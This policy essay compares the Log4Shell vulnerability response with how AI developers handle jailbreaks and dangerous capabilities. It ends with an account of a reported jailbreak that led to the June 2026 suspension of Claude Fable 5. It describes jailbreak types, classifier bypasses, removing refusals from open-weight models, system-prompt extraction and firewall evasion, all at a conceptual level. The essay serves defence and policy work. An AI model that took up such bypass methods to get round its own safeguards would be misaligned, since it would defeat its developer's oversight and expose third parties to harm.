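# Log4Shell as a precedent for handling jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities in deployed AI models

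## Software flaws, jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities

Log4Shell was a security flaw in Log4j, a free software library that many programs use to log their own activity. It became public in December 2021 and set off one of the largest emergency repair efforts in the history of software, yet vulnerable copies stayed in use for years. Developers of large AI models now face a similar problem when someone reports a way around the measures that keep a model from giving dangerous help, or when tests show that a model can do something its developer did not expect. By then, many people may already be using the model. Software companies have decades of experience handling problems discovered in products already in use. How much of that experience applies to AI models depends on what is wrong in each case and who can fix it.

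### What happens when someone finds a software flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. A patch is a changed version of the software that removes the vulnerability once installed. Owners who cannot install a patch yet can limit the harm with a stopgap, such as a filter or a changed setting.

A flaw in Google's Chrome browser is a routine example. The researcher Shaheen Fazim reported it on 11 February 2026, and Google released a fix two days later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Warns of In the Wild Exploit*. It was a "use after free" error, meaning that the program kept using a piece of memory after giving it up. An attacker could use a specially built web page to run code inside the browser's sandbox, a walled-off area meant to contain such damage. Attackers already had a working exploit. The Canadian Centre for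 Cyber Security listed the affected versions in its *Google Chrome security advisory (AV26-130)* (2026) and urged users and administrators to update.

The flaw is numbered CVE-2026-2441 under Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public numbering system for software vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *Terminology* explains that these numbers let several parties discuss and share information about a flaw and know that they mean the same one. CVEFeed's *Google Chromium CSS Use-After-Free Vulnerability* (2026) lists the flaw's severity as 8.8 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Under the current versions of CVSS, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "High" and scores of 9.0 or more are "Critical".

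*Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database, warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The database publishes only base scores, which reflect the innate characteristics of a flaw, not how many machines have it or whether anyone is attacking them. When a vendor announces a flaw but gives no details, the database's analysts assume the worst and score it 10.0.

Google withheld the technical details of the Chrome flaw while users updated. This is an example of coordinated disclosure, in which a finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and the details are published at an agreed later time. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) is the usual handbook, published by the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled such reports since 1988. It divides the work into stages: the finder reports the flaw, the vendor checks the report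 and ranks it against others, engineers prepare a fix, the parties publish, and whoever runs the software installs the fix. Throughout, everyone who knows of the flaw keeps asking what to do about it and who else needs to know, until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell.

An embargo is an agreed period of secrecy before a flaw is disclosed. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* recommends advance notice under embargo mainly where other companies run the software on their users' behalf, so that they can patch quickly after disclosure. But each additional recipient could leak or misuse the information, and giving notice delays the patch. Google faces a similar trade-off. It announced 28 security fixes in June in its *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), with a note that bug details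 may stay restricted until most users have the fix, and for longer if the bug is in a third-party library that other projects depend on and have not yet fixed. Log4Shell was a flaw in this kind of library, Log4j.

The CERT Coordination Center also distinguishes between a product, which is what a vendor releases, and an instance, which is one running copy of it. Google fixed the product on 13 February, but each instance stayed vulnerable until it received the update.

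### How developers keep a model from giving dangerous help

A large language model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training. A program runs the model on a huge amount of text, compares its predictions with the words that came next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including instructions for a crime. Developers therefore train it further, on requests with better and worse answers, and reward it for helping with harmless requests and declining dangerous ones. Because nobody writes the behaviour line by line, there is no written rule about explosives, for example, for an engineer to look up.

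Refusal training sometimes fails, so developers add other safeguards around the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes several layers of safeguards for Claude Fable 5, which the AI company released in June 2026. Separate, smaller AI systems called safety classifiers screen requests and answers. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happens in under 5% of sessions.

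Other layers of protection restrict access or monitor use beyond a single request. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and at launch Anthropic limited it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. For both models, the company also keeps all traffic for 30 days so that its staff can look for attacks that show up only across many requests.

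Classifiers are trained systems and make mistakes. OpenAI, for instance, began training an internal tool called Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for reproducing correct human judgements on how a written policy applied to a piece of content. Anthropic allows for such mistakes by setting its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. The company made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and accepted that users would find this frustrating.

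### A broken safeguard and a dangerous skill

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a particular answer or kind of task, while a universal one works across a wide range of forbidden requests, as the "Do Anything Now" prompt did with early versions of ChatGPT.

Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak differ. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works on many different requests, even in unrelated domains. Anthropic uses the term for a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. A technique that unblocked everything to do with cyberattacks but nothing in biology would clearly be universal by Anthropic's definition, but less clearly by CNAS's. The meaning of a claim that a model has "no known universal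 jailbreak" therefore depends on which definition the speaker is using. Anthropic also has a category below the narrow harmful jailbreak, called a minor jailbreak, which gets past the classifier but unblocks a request within the safety margin, where requests are very unlikely to be harmful.

Serious jailbreaks are not rare. The UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a universal one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, as CNAS recounts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, using combinations of simple public techniques. (In the other two models, evidently, the search went worse, so good safeguards do buy something.)

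A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm, whether or not its safeguards hold. The usual measure is capability gain, or uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with the model than with the tools already available. A model that only explains what any search engine would find provides no uplift, however alarming the subject.

Fable 5's underlying model finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and strong safeguards restrict this dangerous capability. In Anthropic's own tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, although nobody in those tests was trying to evade the safeguards. Tests in which people attack the safeguards are more informative. Outside researchers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, a programme that invites people to find and report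 flaws, and produced no universal jailbreak. The AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial testing window. It is fair to call safeguards with this record sound but not impassable, and Anthropic itself thinks it is likely impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely.

OpenAI's gpt-oss is nearly the reverse case. OpenAI released its weights for anyone to download in 2025, and a determined user can remove the refusals from such a model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) notes that people had already published "uncensored" versions of many earlier open models. OpenAI's researchers therefore assumed the safeguards would fail and asked what an attacker would gain. They trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at hacking challenges and, with web browsing, at tasks related to biological threats. According to the abstract on OpenAI's page *Estimating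 worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, even this version fell short of o3, an OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" threshold of danger in both fields. The finding covers two fields and one company's threshold, and it dates from 2025. Within those limits, a jailbreak of gpt-oss gives an attacker very little, whereas a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would give them skills that Anthropic was unwilling to release without protection.

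Developers can also be surprised by what their models can do. Anthropic tested its Mythos-class models on predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They beat specialised protein models even though the company had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. This risk comes from the capability itself, not from a failed safeguard or a jailbreak.

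### Who can change a model that people are already using

Most people use a hosted model, which they reach over the internet and which runs on computers controlled by its developer or a cloud partner. A developer that runs the model itself can change the weights or the classifiers centrally, and users get the new version without doing anything. Ordinary online services have the same advantage. The CERT Coordination Center observes that their operators can often get a fix to most customers quickly, while fixes for installed software arrive more slowly because each customer has to act.

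Two organisations are involved when a model is offered through a cloud partner. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Anthropic's models through their cloud platforms. The developer still decides what the model is, but a change may reach the partner's customers on a different day from the developer's own. When Fable 5 returned after a suspension in the summer of 2026, Anthropic gave a date for its own services but promised access on the three cloud platforms only "as quickly as possible".

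Some business customers pin their product to a specific dated version of a model because they have tested that version and do not want its behaviour to change. The developer can still retire a pinned version or change a classifier that runs in front of it. But the customer keeps using the same weights until it moves to a newer version or the developer forces it to.

A developer may also license a closed model for customers to install on their own machines, usually because their data must stay on site. Much as with Chrome, the developer can produce a better version, but the customer has to install it.

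An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. OpenAI points users of gpt-oss to a public download page and to instructions for running the model locally and fine-tuning it, that is, training it further for their own purposes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* warns that once the weights are out, attackers could fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, and OpenAI would be unable to add protections or revoke access. A downstream copy is any copy of a model, or any model derived from it, that the developer does not control. OpenAI can publish a safer version of gpt-oss, but it cannot make people who hold downstream copies switch to it, and those who want dangerous help have the least reason to do so.

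One model is often available through several of these routes at once, sometimes inside another company's product. An organisation that offers such a product is called a deployer. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common system of reporting AI flaws, uses Claude as an example. Claude comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or products such as the code editor Cursor. Developers told the researchers that they need the version and the access route, as well as the model's name, to repair a flaw. Most existing report forms collect only the name.

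### Why a refusal has no line to correct

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute suggested that bug bounties for safeguard bypasses could help in the way vulnerability disclosure helps ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Jailbreaks closely resemble software flaws in how people find and report them, but less so in how developers fix them.

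| | Flaw in installed software | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Jailbreak of an open-weight model | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is faulty | Code, or sometimes a setting or design | The learned boundary between requests that pass and requests that do not | The same boundary, which any holder of the weights can also train away | Perhaps nothing: the skill itself is the hazard |
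| Who is in danger | Whoever runs the unpatched copy, and people who rely on it | Mostly third parties, such as the target of a cyberattack | Mostly third parties | Mostly third parties |
| Who can repair it | The vendor or maintainers | The developer | The developer for new releases, each holder for existing copies | No one by a simple patch; the developer can restrict access or add safeguards |
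| Who must act for the repair to work | Everyone who runs a copy | The developer, plus any cloud partner or customer on a pinned version | Every holder of a copy, including those who want to misuse it | The developer while it hosts the model; otherwise also the likely targets, who can strengthen their defences |

The most basic difference, shown in the top row, is that a software flaw sits in identifiable code. A model learns the boundary of what it refuses from examples, so there is no line of code to correct.

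Software security officially treats a vulnerability as a flaw in code. NVD's *Vulnerabilities* (2022) uses the CVE Program's definition, which describes "a weakness in the computational logic (e.g., code)" that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, and adds that the remedy "typically involves coding changes". Jailbreaks fit this definition poorly, because a jailbroken model may leak no secrets and keep running normally. The CERT Coordination Center's looser definition could include them, since it covers any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, even an implicit one. It also covers faults of configuration and design, but an engineer can normally identify the setting or design decision responsible and change it.

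To fix the Chrome error, an engineer can trace where the program frees the memory and where it later uses it, then change the code so that the program cannot use the memory after freeing it. The engineer can tell from reading the code that, if the change is right, the error is gone for every web page, including pages no one has written yet.

A model's refusal has no comparable code to read. CNAS explains that machine learning approximates a decision boundary from training data, and that better data can improve the approximation but not perfect it. A developer who retrains a model or a classifier on a reported jailbreak moves the boundary near that prompt. Testers can then try the prompt and thousands of variations on it and count how many still get through, but this doesn't prove that a prompt unlike any of them would be blocked. The retraining may also block harmless requests that used to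 pass.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded from this in *Securing AI* (2022) that patches for machine-learning systems often fix a flaw only partly, at considerable expense or with a loss of performance, and that disclosures should emphasise mitigations over patches. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing about current models four years later, are more optimistic. They argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, and they dispute Google's position that such fixes need long-term effort, since some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because fixing a reported jailbreak is much easier than building a model that has none, and most of the pessimism is about the harder task.

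Sometimes it is unclear who should respond to a flaw in AI models. The CERT Coordination Center once issued a notice that carefully altered inputs can cause errors in any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights step by step to reduce error. The inventors of the method could publish another paper, but that would not fix the systems already in use, and no one had a list of the companies whose products were affected.

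Google's patch for Chrome removed a known fault, and Google could deliver it to every copy whose owner accepted the update. The developer of a hosted model is well placed to deliver an update to all users but can only approximate removing a fault. The developer of an open-weight model has trouble with both.

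## How Log4Shell was disclosed and patched

The volunteers who maintain Log4j could fix its code, much as Google fixed Chrome's, but they could not deliver the fix to users. Other programmers build Log4j into their own products, and the maintainers do not know who those programmers are. The fullest account of what followed is the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts that gathered evidence from nearly 80 organisations and individuals.

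### How a logged message could take over a server

Programs keep logs so that engineers can later check what happened, such as who signed in, what a customer searched for, or which request caused an error. Java programmers can use Log4j to keep these logs. Thousands of software packages contain it, and developers downloaded it 28.6 million times in the three months before the Log4Shell flaw came to light. The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, hosts the project and provides procedures for the volunteers who maintain Log4j.

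When Log4j writes text to a file, it also scans the text for expressions called lookups and replaces each one with a value, such as the machine's name, that it fetches from somewhere else. In July 2013 a member of the open-source community asked for a new kind of lookup based on the Java Naming and Directory Interface (JNDI), which Java programs use to fetch data or pieces of software by name, including from other computers. The requester supplied the code, and the maintainers reviewed and accepted it.

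The new feature worked as designed, but Log4j carried out lookups wherever it found them, including in text from strangers. An attacker could type a lookup naming their own server into anything the program was likely to log, such as a username field, a search box or a chat message in the game Minecraft. When Log4j logged the text, it contacted that server, which replied with code that the program loaded and ran.

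The attacker needed no account on the target system and no mistake by a user, so analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0. Software written in other languages could also be exposed, because it might pass the attacker's text to a Java system behind it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects the networks of civilian government departments, warned of this in *ED 22-02* (2021), its emergency directive about Log4j.

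CISA spoke of hundreds of millions of affected devices, but nobody had an actual count. *Apache Log4j CVEs*, a public statement made during the crisis by the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, said any number would be "most likely wrong by a wide margin".

The flaw had been in the code for eight years. In 2016, researchers at the Black Hat security conference showed how attackers could run code by abusing JNDI lookups, but nobody connected this to Log4j. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that a security expert reviewing the feature in 2013 could have found the problem, but that the volunteer maintainers had no access to one. Christian Grobmeier, one of the maintainers, doubted that more money would have helped. In The Record's interview *The Apache Log4j team talks about the Log4Shell patching process*, he instead asked companies that use Log4j to help develop it.

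### From a private email to a public exploit

On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at the cloud division of the Chinese company Alibaba, emailed Apache a description of the flaw, the location of the faulty code and a proof of concept (a small working demonstration of an attack). "The vulnerability has a major impact," Chen wrote, according to Bloomberg's *Inside the Race to Fix a Potentially Disastrous Software Flaw*. One maintainer told Bloomberg that some of the team were surprised at how bad it was.

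Apache decided against a formal embargo because it thought one would be impractical with so many organisations using Log4j. Instead, it set out to release a patch as quickly as it could. Chen promised not to discuss the vulnerability until the release, so keeping it secret depended on the discretion of a few people.

However, Log4j's developers worked on the fix in public, posting proposed changes on the code-sharing site GitHub. On 29 November they posted a change that would stop Log4j from acting on lookups in messages by default. The next day they posted a second, titled "Restrict LDAP access via JNDI". LDAP is one of the protocols that JNDI can use to contact another computer, and a reader who knew about the 2016 research could have worked backwards from that title to the flaw. Attackers routinely do this with published fixes. In 2022, for example, they reverse-engineered updates from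 the software company VMware within 48 hours.

The earliest known use of the exploit came two days after the first proposal. *Exploitation of Log4j CVE-2021-44228 before public disclosure and evolution of evasion*, by Graham-Cumming and Martinho, reports three attempts on 1 December, found by searching the past records of Cloudflare, an internet security company. Cisco researchers saw their first on 2 December, according to The Record's *Log4Shell attacks began two weeks ago, Cisco and Cloudflare say* (2021).

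These attempts look more like tests than a campaign. One company told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the activity it saw on those days was consistent with someone trying out Chen's proof of concept. The Board examined classified and public information and could not confirm any further use before 9 December. It did not establish who ran the tests.

Apache added the fix to its main code on 5 December according to the Board, or on 4 December according to Burton, Kim and colleagues at the security company Infoblox. On 6 December it posted a release candidate, a near-final version for checking, but published no security warning with it. For the next three days the corrected code was publicly available, but the people who ran Log4j had no reason to look for it.

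On 9 December a Chinese security company called BoundaryX posted a partly blacked-out screenshot of a working exploit on the messaging service WeChat. The post analysed the release candidate, so the Cyber Safety Review Board thought it reasonable to suppose that BoundaryX, or someone connected with it, had discovered the flaw by reading the fix. BoundaryX did not reply to the Board's questions, and the Board could not verify the idea. Chen alerted Apache at 14:06 UTC and added, "Please hurry up." (Bloomberg dates this email to 8 December, but the Board gives the time at which it arrived.)

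The exploit also appeared on Twitter. Burton and colleagues found a tweet from about 7:00 UTC by someone who had also put exploit code on GitHub, while Graham-Cumming and Martinho date the disclosure to a tweet at 14:25 UTC, since deleted. At 14:34 UTC, someone tried the exploit on a gaming website.

Apache brought its release forward and published version 2.15.0 on 10 December, sixteen days after Chen's report and about one day after the exploit became public. It published the identifier CVE-2021-44228 at the same time. Even a rushed release took time, because volunteers built the software on their own computers and signed it by hand. Piotr Karwasz, who now leads Apache's logging projects, recalls in *Lessons from Log4Shell* that a full build took hours and that a failure near the end meant starting again. By 2024, his team had cut the process to about 30 minutes.

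The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded from this sequence that developers should treat a visible code change, comment or release candidate containing a security fix as public disclosure, and should issue their warning at the same time. By this standard, Log4Shell became public on 29 November, eleven days before Apache announced it. But a warning on that date would have reached users before they had a finished release to install. A project that adopts the rule therefore needs a stopgap ready to recommend or somewhere private to write the fix.

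### Why the first fix did not hold

Version 2.15.0 disabled lookups in messages by default and limited JNDI connections to the machine running the program. *Apache Log4j Security Vulnerabilities*, the Apache Software Foundation's official list of Log4j flaws, reports that both changes left gaps.

The first gap was in how Log4j handled text outside the message. Owners can set Log4j to add context to every entry, such as the user's login name, and some did this with a lookup in the program's configuration. An attacker who controlled the login name could put a JNDI lookup in it. The limit on connections should have stopped Log4j from contacting the attacker's server, but researchers found ways around it.

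Apache released version 2.16.0 on 13 December. It believed at first that the remaining flaw would only let an attacker crash a program, and rated its severity 3.7 out of 10. Researchers then used the flaw to leak information and to run code on macOS and several kinds of Linux, and Apache raised the rating to 9.0. Until then, users had reason to put off the second update, because the published rating understated the risk.

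Version 2.16.0 also removed message lookups from the software, whereas 2.15.0 had only switched them off. Log4j no longer had the code to act on a lookup in a message, however an attacker worded it.

| Release | Flaw made public (December 2021) | Severity | What an attacker could do without it | What the release changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | 10th | 10.0 | Run code by getting text into a log message | Turned off lookups in messages by default and limited JNDI connections to the local machine |
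| 2.16.0 | 14th | 9.0, at first 3.7 | Run code or leak data, if the log's layout used a lookup to add context that the attacker controlled | Removed lookups in messages and turned off JNDI by default |
| 2.17.0 | 18th | 5.9 | Crash the program with a lookup that referred to itself, under the same kind of layout | Stopped following lookups nested inside other lookups, except in the configuration, and removed LDAP |
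| 2.17.1 | 28th | 6.6 | Run code, but only with permission to change the logging configuration | Restricted the JNDI addresses that the component for logging to a database would accept |

The flaws behind the last two releases were much less dangerous. Both had been in the code for years, so the emergency repairs had not caused them. Grobmeier told The Record that many people were suddenly reading the code, and that a number of the problems they found were unrelated to Log4Shell. Several years later, in GitHub's *Inside the breach that broke the internet*, he compared the experience to handling "a bag of water with a hole", where another hole appears when one is patched.

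System owners who worked through the first weekend to install Log4j 2.15.0 had to install another update within days, then decide whether to install each of two more. Many products also still contained Log4j 1, which Apache had stopped supporting in 2015. It had a related flaw that was harder to exploit. Apache did not patch that flaw and told users to move to Log4j 2.

### Settings, removed components and network filters

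Many owners of affected systems could not install even the first patched release right away. Log4j was often built into another company's product, so they had to wait for that company to issue its own update. In the meantime they relied on stopgaps, some of which worked much better than others.

The easiest mitigation was to change a setting. Apache initially told people running recent versions of Log4j that they could turn off lookups in messages, and suggested a similar configuration change for some older versions. It later withdrew both recommendations and listed them as "discredited" measures. Some programs reached the lookup code by other paths that the settings did not cover, so anyone who had only changed the setting might still be exposed.

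Deleting the component that carried out JNDI lookups, one small file in the library, worked better. This prevented the attack that let a stranger run code, and the Apache Software Foundation kept listing this step on its page as the alternative for owners who could not upgrade. Attackers could still misuse other kinds of lookup to crash the program or expose private data to people who could read the logs, so Apache continued to describe upgrading as the only real solution.

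Filters had a more mixed record. A web application firewall inspects requests on their way to a website and blocks those that resemble known attacks. Early attackers sent the malicious lookup as plain text, and simple rules caught it. They soon learned to use Log4j's own lookup features to break it into harmless-looking fragments, which Log4j then reassembled. Graham-Cumming and Martinho report that Cloudflare blocked an average of 5,483 requests a minute on 10 December and 27,439 a minute two days later. Those figures count only blocked requests, not attacks that got through. A filter on web traffic also cannot stop malicious text that reaches a log by another route.

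CISA's *Emergency Directive 22-02*, a list of stopgaps for government departments, called these firewalls "an important, but incomplete, solution". CISA expected attackers to get past them but recommended them partly because they would give security staff fewer alerts to examine.

Disguising text to get past a firewall closely resembles writing a jailbreak to get past a safety classifier. In both cases, a filter has to recognise dangerous text before it reaches a system that can interpret many more forms of it than the filter can. The firewall's task was easier because every lookup has to begin with the same few characters, while a dangerous question in ordinary English has no such marker. Cloudflare's engineers advised firewall makers to treat any request containing those characters as suspicious.

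As a stopgap, some owners also blocked outgoing connections from vulnerable machines so that Log4j could not fetch anything from an attacker's server. Others altered the faulty code in running programs, or disconnected machines from the network until an update arrived. CISA thought it was usually better to plan a shutdown than to have an attacker force one. It advised departments to start with quick, simple measures while they worked on more complete ones, and expected many systems to need several measures.

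### The emergency response

On 10 December, the day version 2.15.0 came out, CISA urged everyone to update and added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Three days later its director, Jen Easterly, told industry leaders that Log4Shell was among the most serious flaws she had seen in her career, "if not the most serious".

Many defenders struggled most with finding Log4j. On 13 December CISA opened a public list of affected products on GitHub, with advice for each. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont and staff at the Dutch national cybersecurity centre helped set it up, and researchers and vendors then added to it. One company's answer about a product could then serve everyone who owned it. CISA could not check some of the advice it passed on, and told readers to verify it themselves.

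The emergency directive, issued on 17 December, gave civilian departments until 5 pm on 23 December to identify every system that accepted data from the internet and check its software against the shared list. They had to patch affected software, apply an approved stopgap or take the software off the network. They also had to assume that attackers had already broken in and look for signs of it, because a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside. Departments had until 28 December to report every affected application to CISA.

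Two more Log4j flaws became public after CISA issued the directive. The first, which Apache fixed in version 2.17.0, became public the next day, and the second, fixed in 2.17.1, on the day the reports were due. CISA later closed the directive and moved its requirements into a standing order, under which departments must still install any available updates.

The directive bound only part of the US government, but other bodies added pressure or advice. The Federal Trade Commission warned companies that it would use its full legal authority against those that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard anecdotal reports that this warning prompted a good deal of patching. On 22 December, CISA and other cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance titled *Mitigating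 Log4Shell and Other Log4j-Related Vulnerabilities*.

The amount of advice became a problem for security teams. Many first heard of the flaw on Twitter, which they found valuable for sharing techniques, but they soon had to choose between advice from researchers, vendors, newspapers and several governments, some of it out of date. With each new release, they had to work out again which version to install. Some used CVSS scores to decide, though these do not measure risk.

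The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the organisations that coped best already knew where they used Log4j and had staff and procedures ready. Few could respond this way at the speed required. One US cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours on protecting its own networks, about what 16 people work in a year. There is no comparable total for the rest of the government or for industry. The response also took time away from other work, including fixing other vulnerabilities, and the Board worried that exhausted staff would leave the profession.

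The maintainers were also tired and mostly unpaid. Grobmeier told GitHub that some stopped sleeping and that the team felt it had to fix the flaw within days or close the project. They received messages of support and abuse. According to Karwasz, two people still do most of the work on Log4j.

### How much harm attackers did

In the months after Log4Shell was disclosed, security companies saw attackers use it to install ransomware, which locks a victim's files for payment, and programs that mine cryptocurrency at the victim's expense. Hackers working for governments exploited it too. In January 2022 the security company Sophos saw a wave of attacks on servers running VMware Horizon, a remote-working product that contained Log4j. The attacks in December 2021 alone were enough to put Log4Shell on CISA's list of the flaws most often exploited that year.

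The Cyber Safety Review Board found less damage than it had expected. When it reported in July 2022, it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j and judged that exploitation had been lower than many experts had predicted. US intelligence agencies told the Board that their own analysis did not contradict its account.

The Board acknowledged that the data were weak. No organisation had an overall picture of attacks across countries and industries. Many companies did not record whether an attacker had used Log4j against them, and most of those that did were not required to report it. The huge counts of attempted attacks were little help, because researchers were also scanning the internet for vulnerable machines and their scans looked much like attacks. Akamai, which carries a large share of web traffic, attributed about 57% of the activity it saw in the first week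 to known malicious actors. Another company attributed much of the early traffic to security firms and researchers.

Even so, an attack that shut down a hospital or a pipeline would probably have come to light, while a quiet theft of data might not have. The Board's finding is therefore better evidence that Log4Shell caused no visible disaster by mid-2022 than that spies made little use of it. The finding also doesn't show how much patching limited the harm. Attackers may have found the flaw less useful than its severity score implied, because an attack that works on one product containing Log4j may need changes to work on another. The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or more, so the danger had not passed when it reported.

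### What the response depended on

Log4j's maintainers needed to produce only one correct fix for all users. Anyone could download the finished release and build it into a product, and it removed the same faulty code wherever it was installed. The first version was wrong, but the maintainers distributed corrections through the same channels. Two overworked volunteers could use the same fix as a company with thousands of engineers, which is why such a small team of maintainers could supply so much of the world's software.

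Nearly everyone who ran Log4j wanted the flaw fixed because it endangered their own servers and data, so most needed information and time more than persuasion. Regulators could put pressure on owners who had less motive to act, since these were usually businesses or public bodies that could be found and penalized.

The warning had to be public because Apache had no list of users to contact privately, and companies that did not know they had Log4j could not have asked to be on one. Publicity also helped attackers, but they already had the exploit by 10 December, so further silence would mainly have kept the information from people who needed to install the patch.

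## How a reported jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later, after the US government learned of a jailbreak and imposed export controls. Anthropic could change or withdraw the model for all its users at once, whereas Apache could publish a fix for Log4j but could not install it on anyone's machines. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new safety classifier. Much of the reporting on the first two days comes from unnamed officials and people close to the companies, whose accounts conflict on some important points, including how much warning Anthropic had.

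### Pliny's claim and Amazon's report

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went only to organisations in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for using its models in cyber defence.

Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, along with what appeared to be the model's system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation begins. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. The company said that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. In Anthropic's view,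 Pliny had overcome the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers that guard against the gravest risks. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the system prompt, at least, matters little, because the company publishes its system prompts and does not treat their disclosure as a security risk.

Researchers at Amazon made a separate, private report. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was among the first companies to receive an earlier Mythos model through Glasswing. Its researchers tested Fable 5 in the week of the launch and found a prompting method that bypassed the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's later description of the report, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

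The government acted on the Amazon report. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, said the warning came from a highly credible partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government. That description fits Amazon much better than a pseudonymous jailbreaker posting screenshots.

### How the report reached the White House

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. It reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned his researchers' findings to White House officials during a call about an unrelated subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because AI-assisted attacks could endanger banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and also told him that he was worried about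 the hacking abilities of all the most advanced models, including those from other companies.

Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, cite a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who gave a different reason for the contact, saying the administration had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Under either account, Anthropic had very little time with the finding before the government heard about it, because Fable 5 had been public for only two days.

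At least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is unclear what they reported. CNAS understood that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, but Anthropic believed that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

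On Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other officials met to decide what to do. An official told Axios that the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. But a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm Eastern, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no further details. A person close to the company told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at about noon, and that he was on the phone within 75 minutes.

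Amodei took part in three calls with about half a dozen senior officials. He argued that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than a jailbreak that would remove all the safeguards. The officials did not accept this. One of them said they had run Amazon's findings past the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt they had "proof".

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 pm. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said the government had offered it only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order, so it probably had the evidence from Amazon, but it had to guess whether the government was relying on the same evidence. Log4j's maintainers were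 better informed from the start, because Chen Zhaojun's first email gave the location of the faulty code and included a working demonstration.

### An export order for a model that nobody ships

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and working for Anthropic, because American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". He threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone but kept its other models available.

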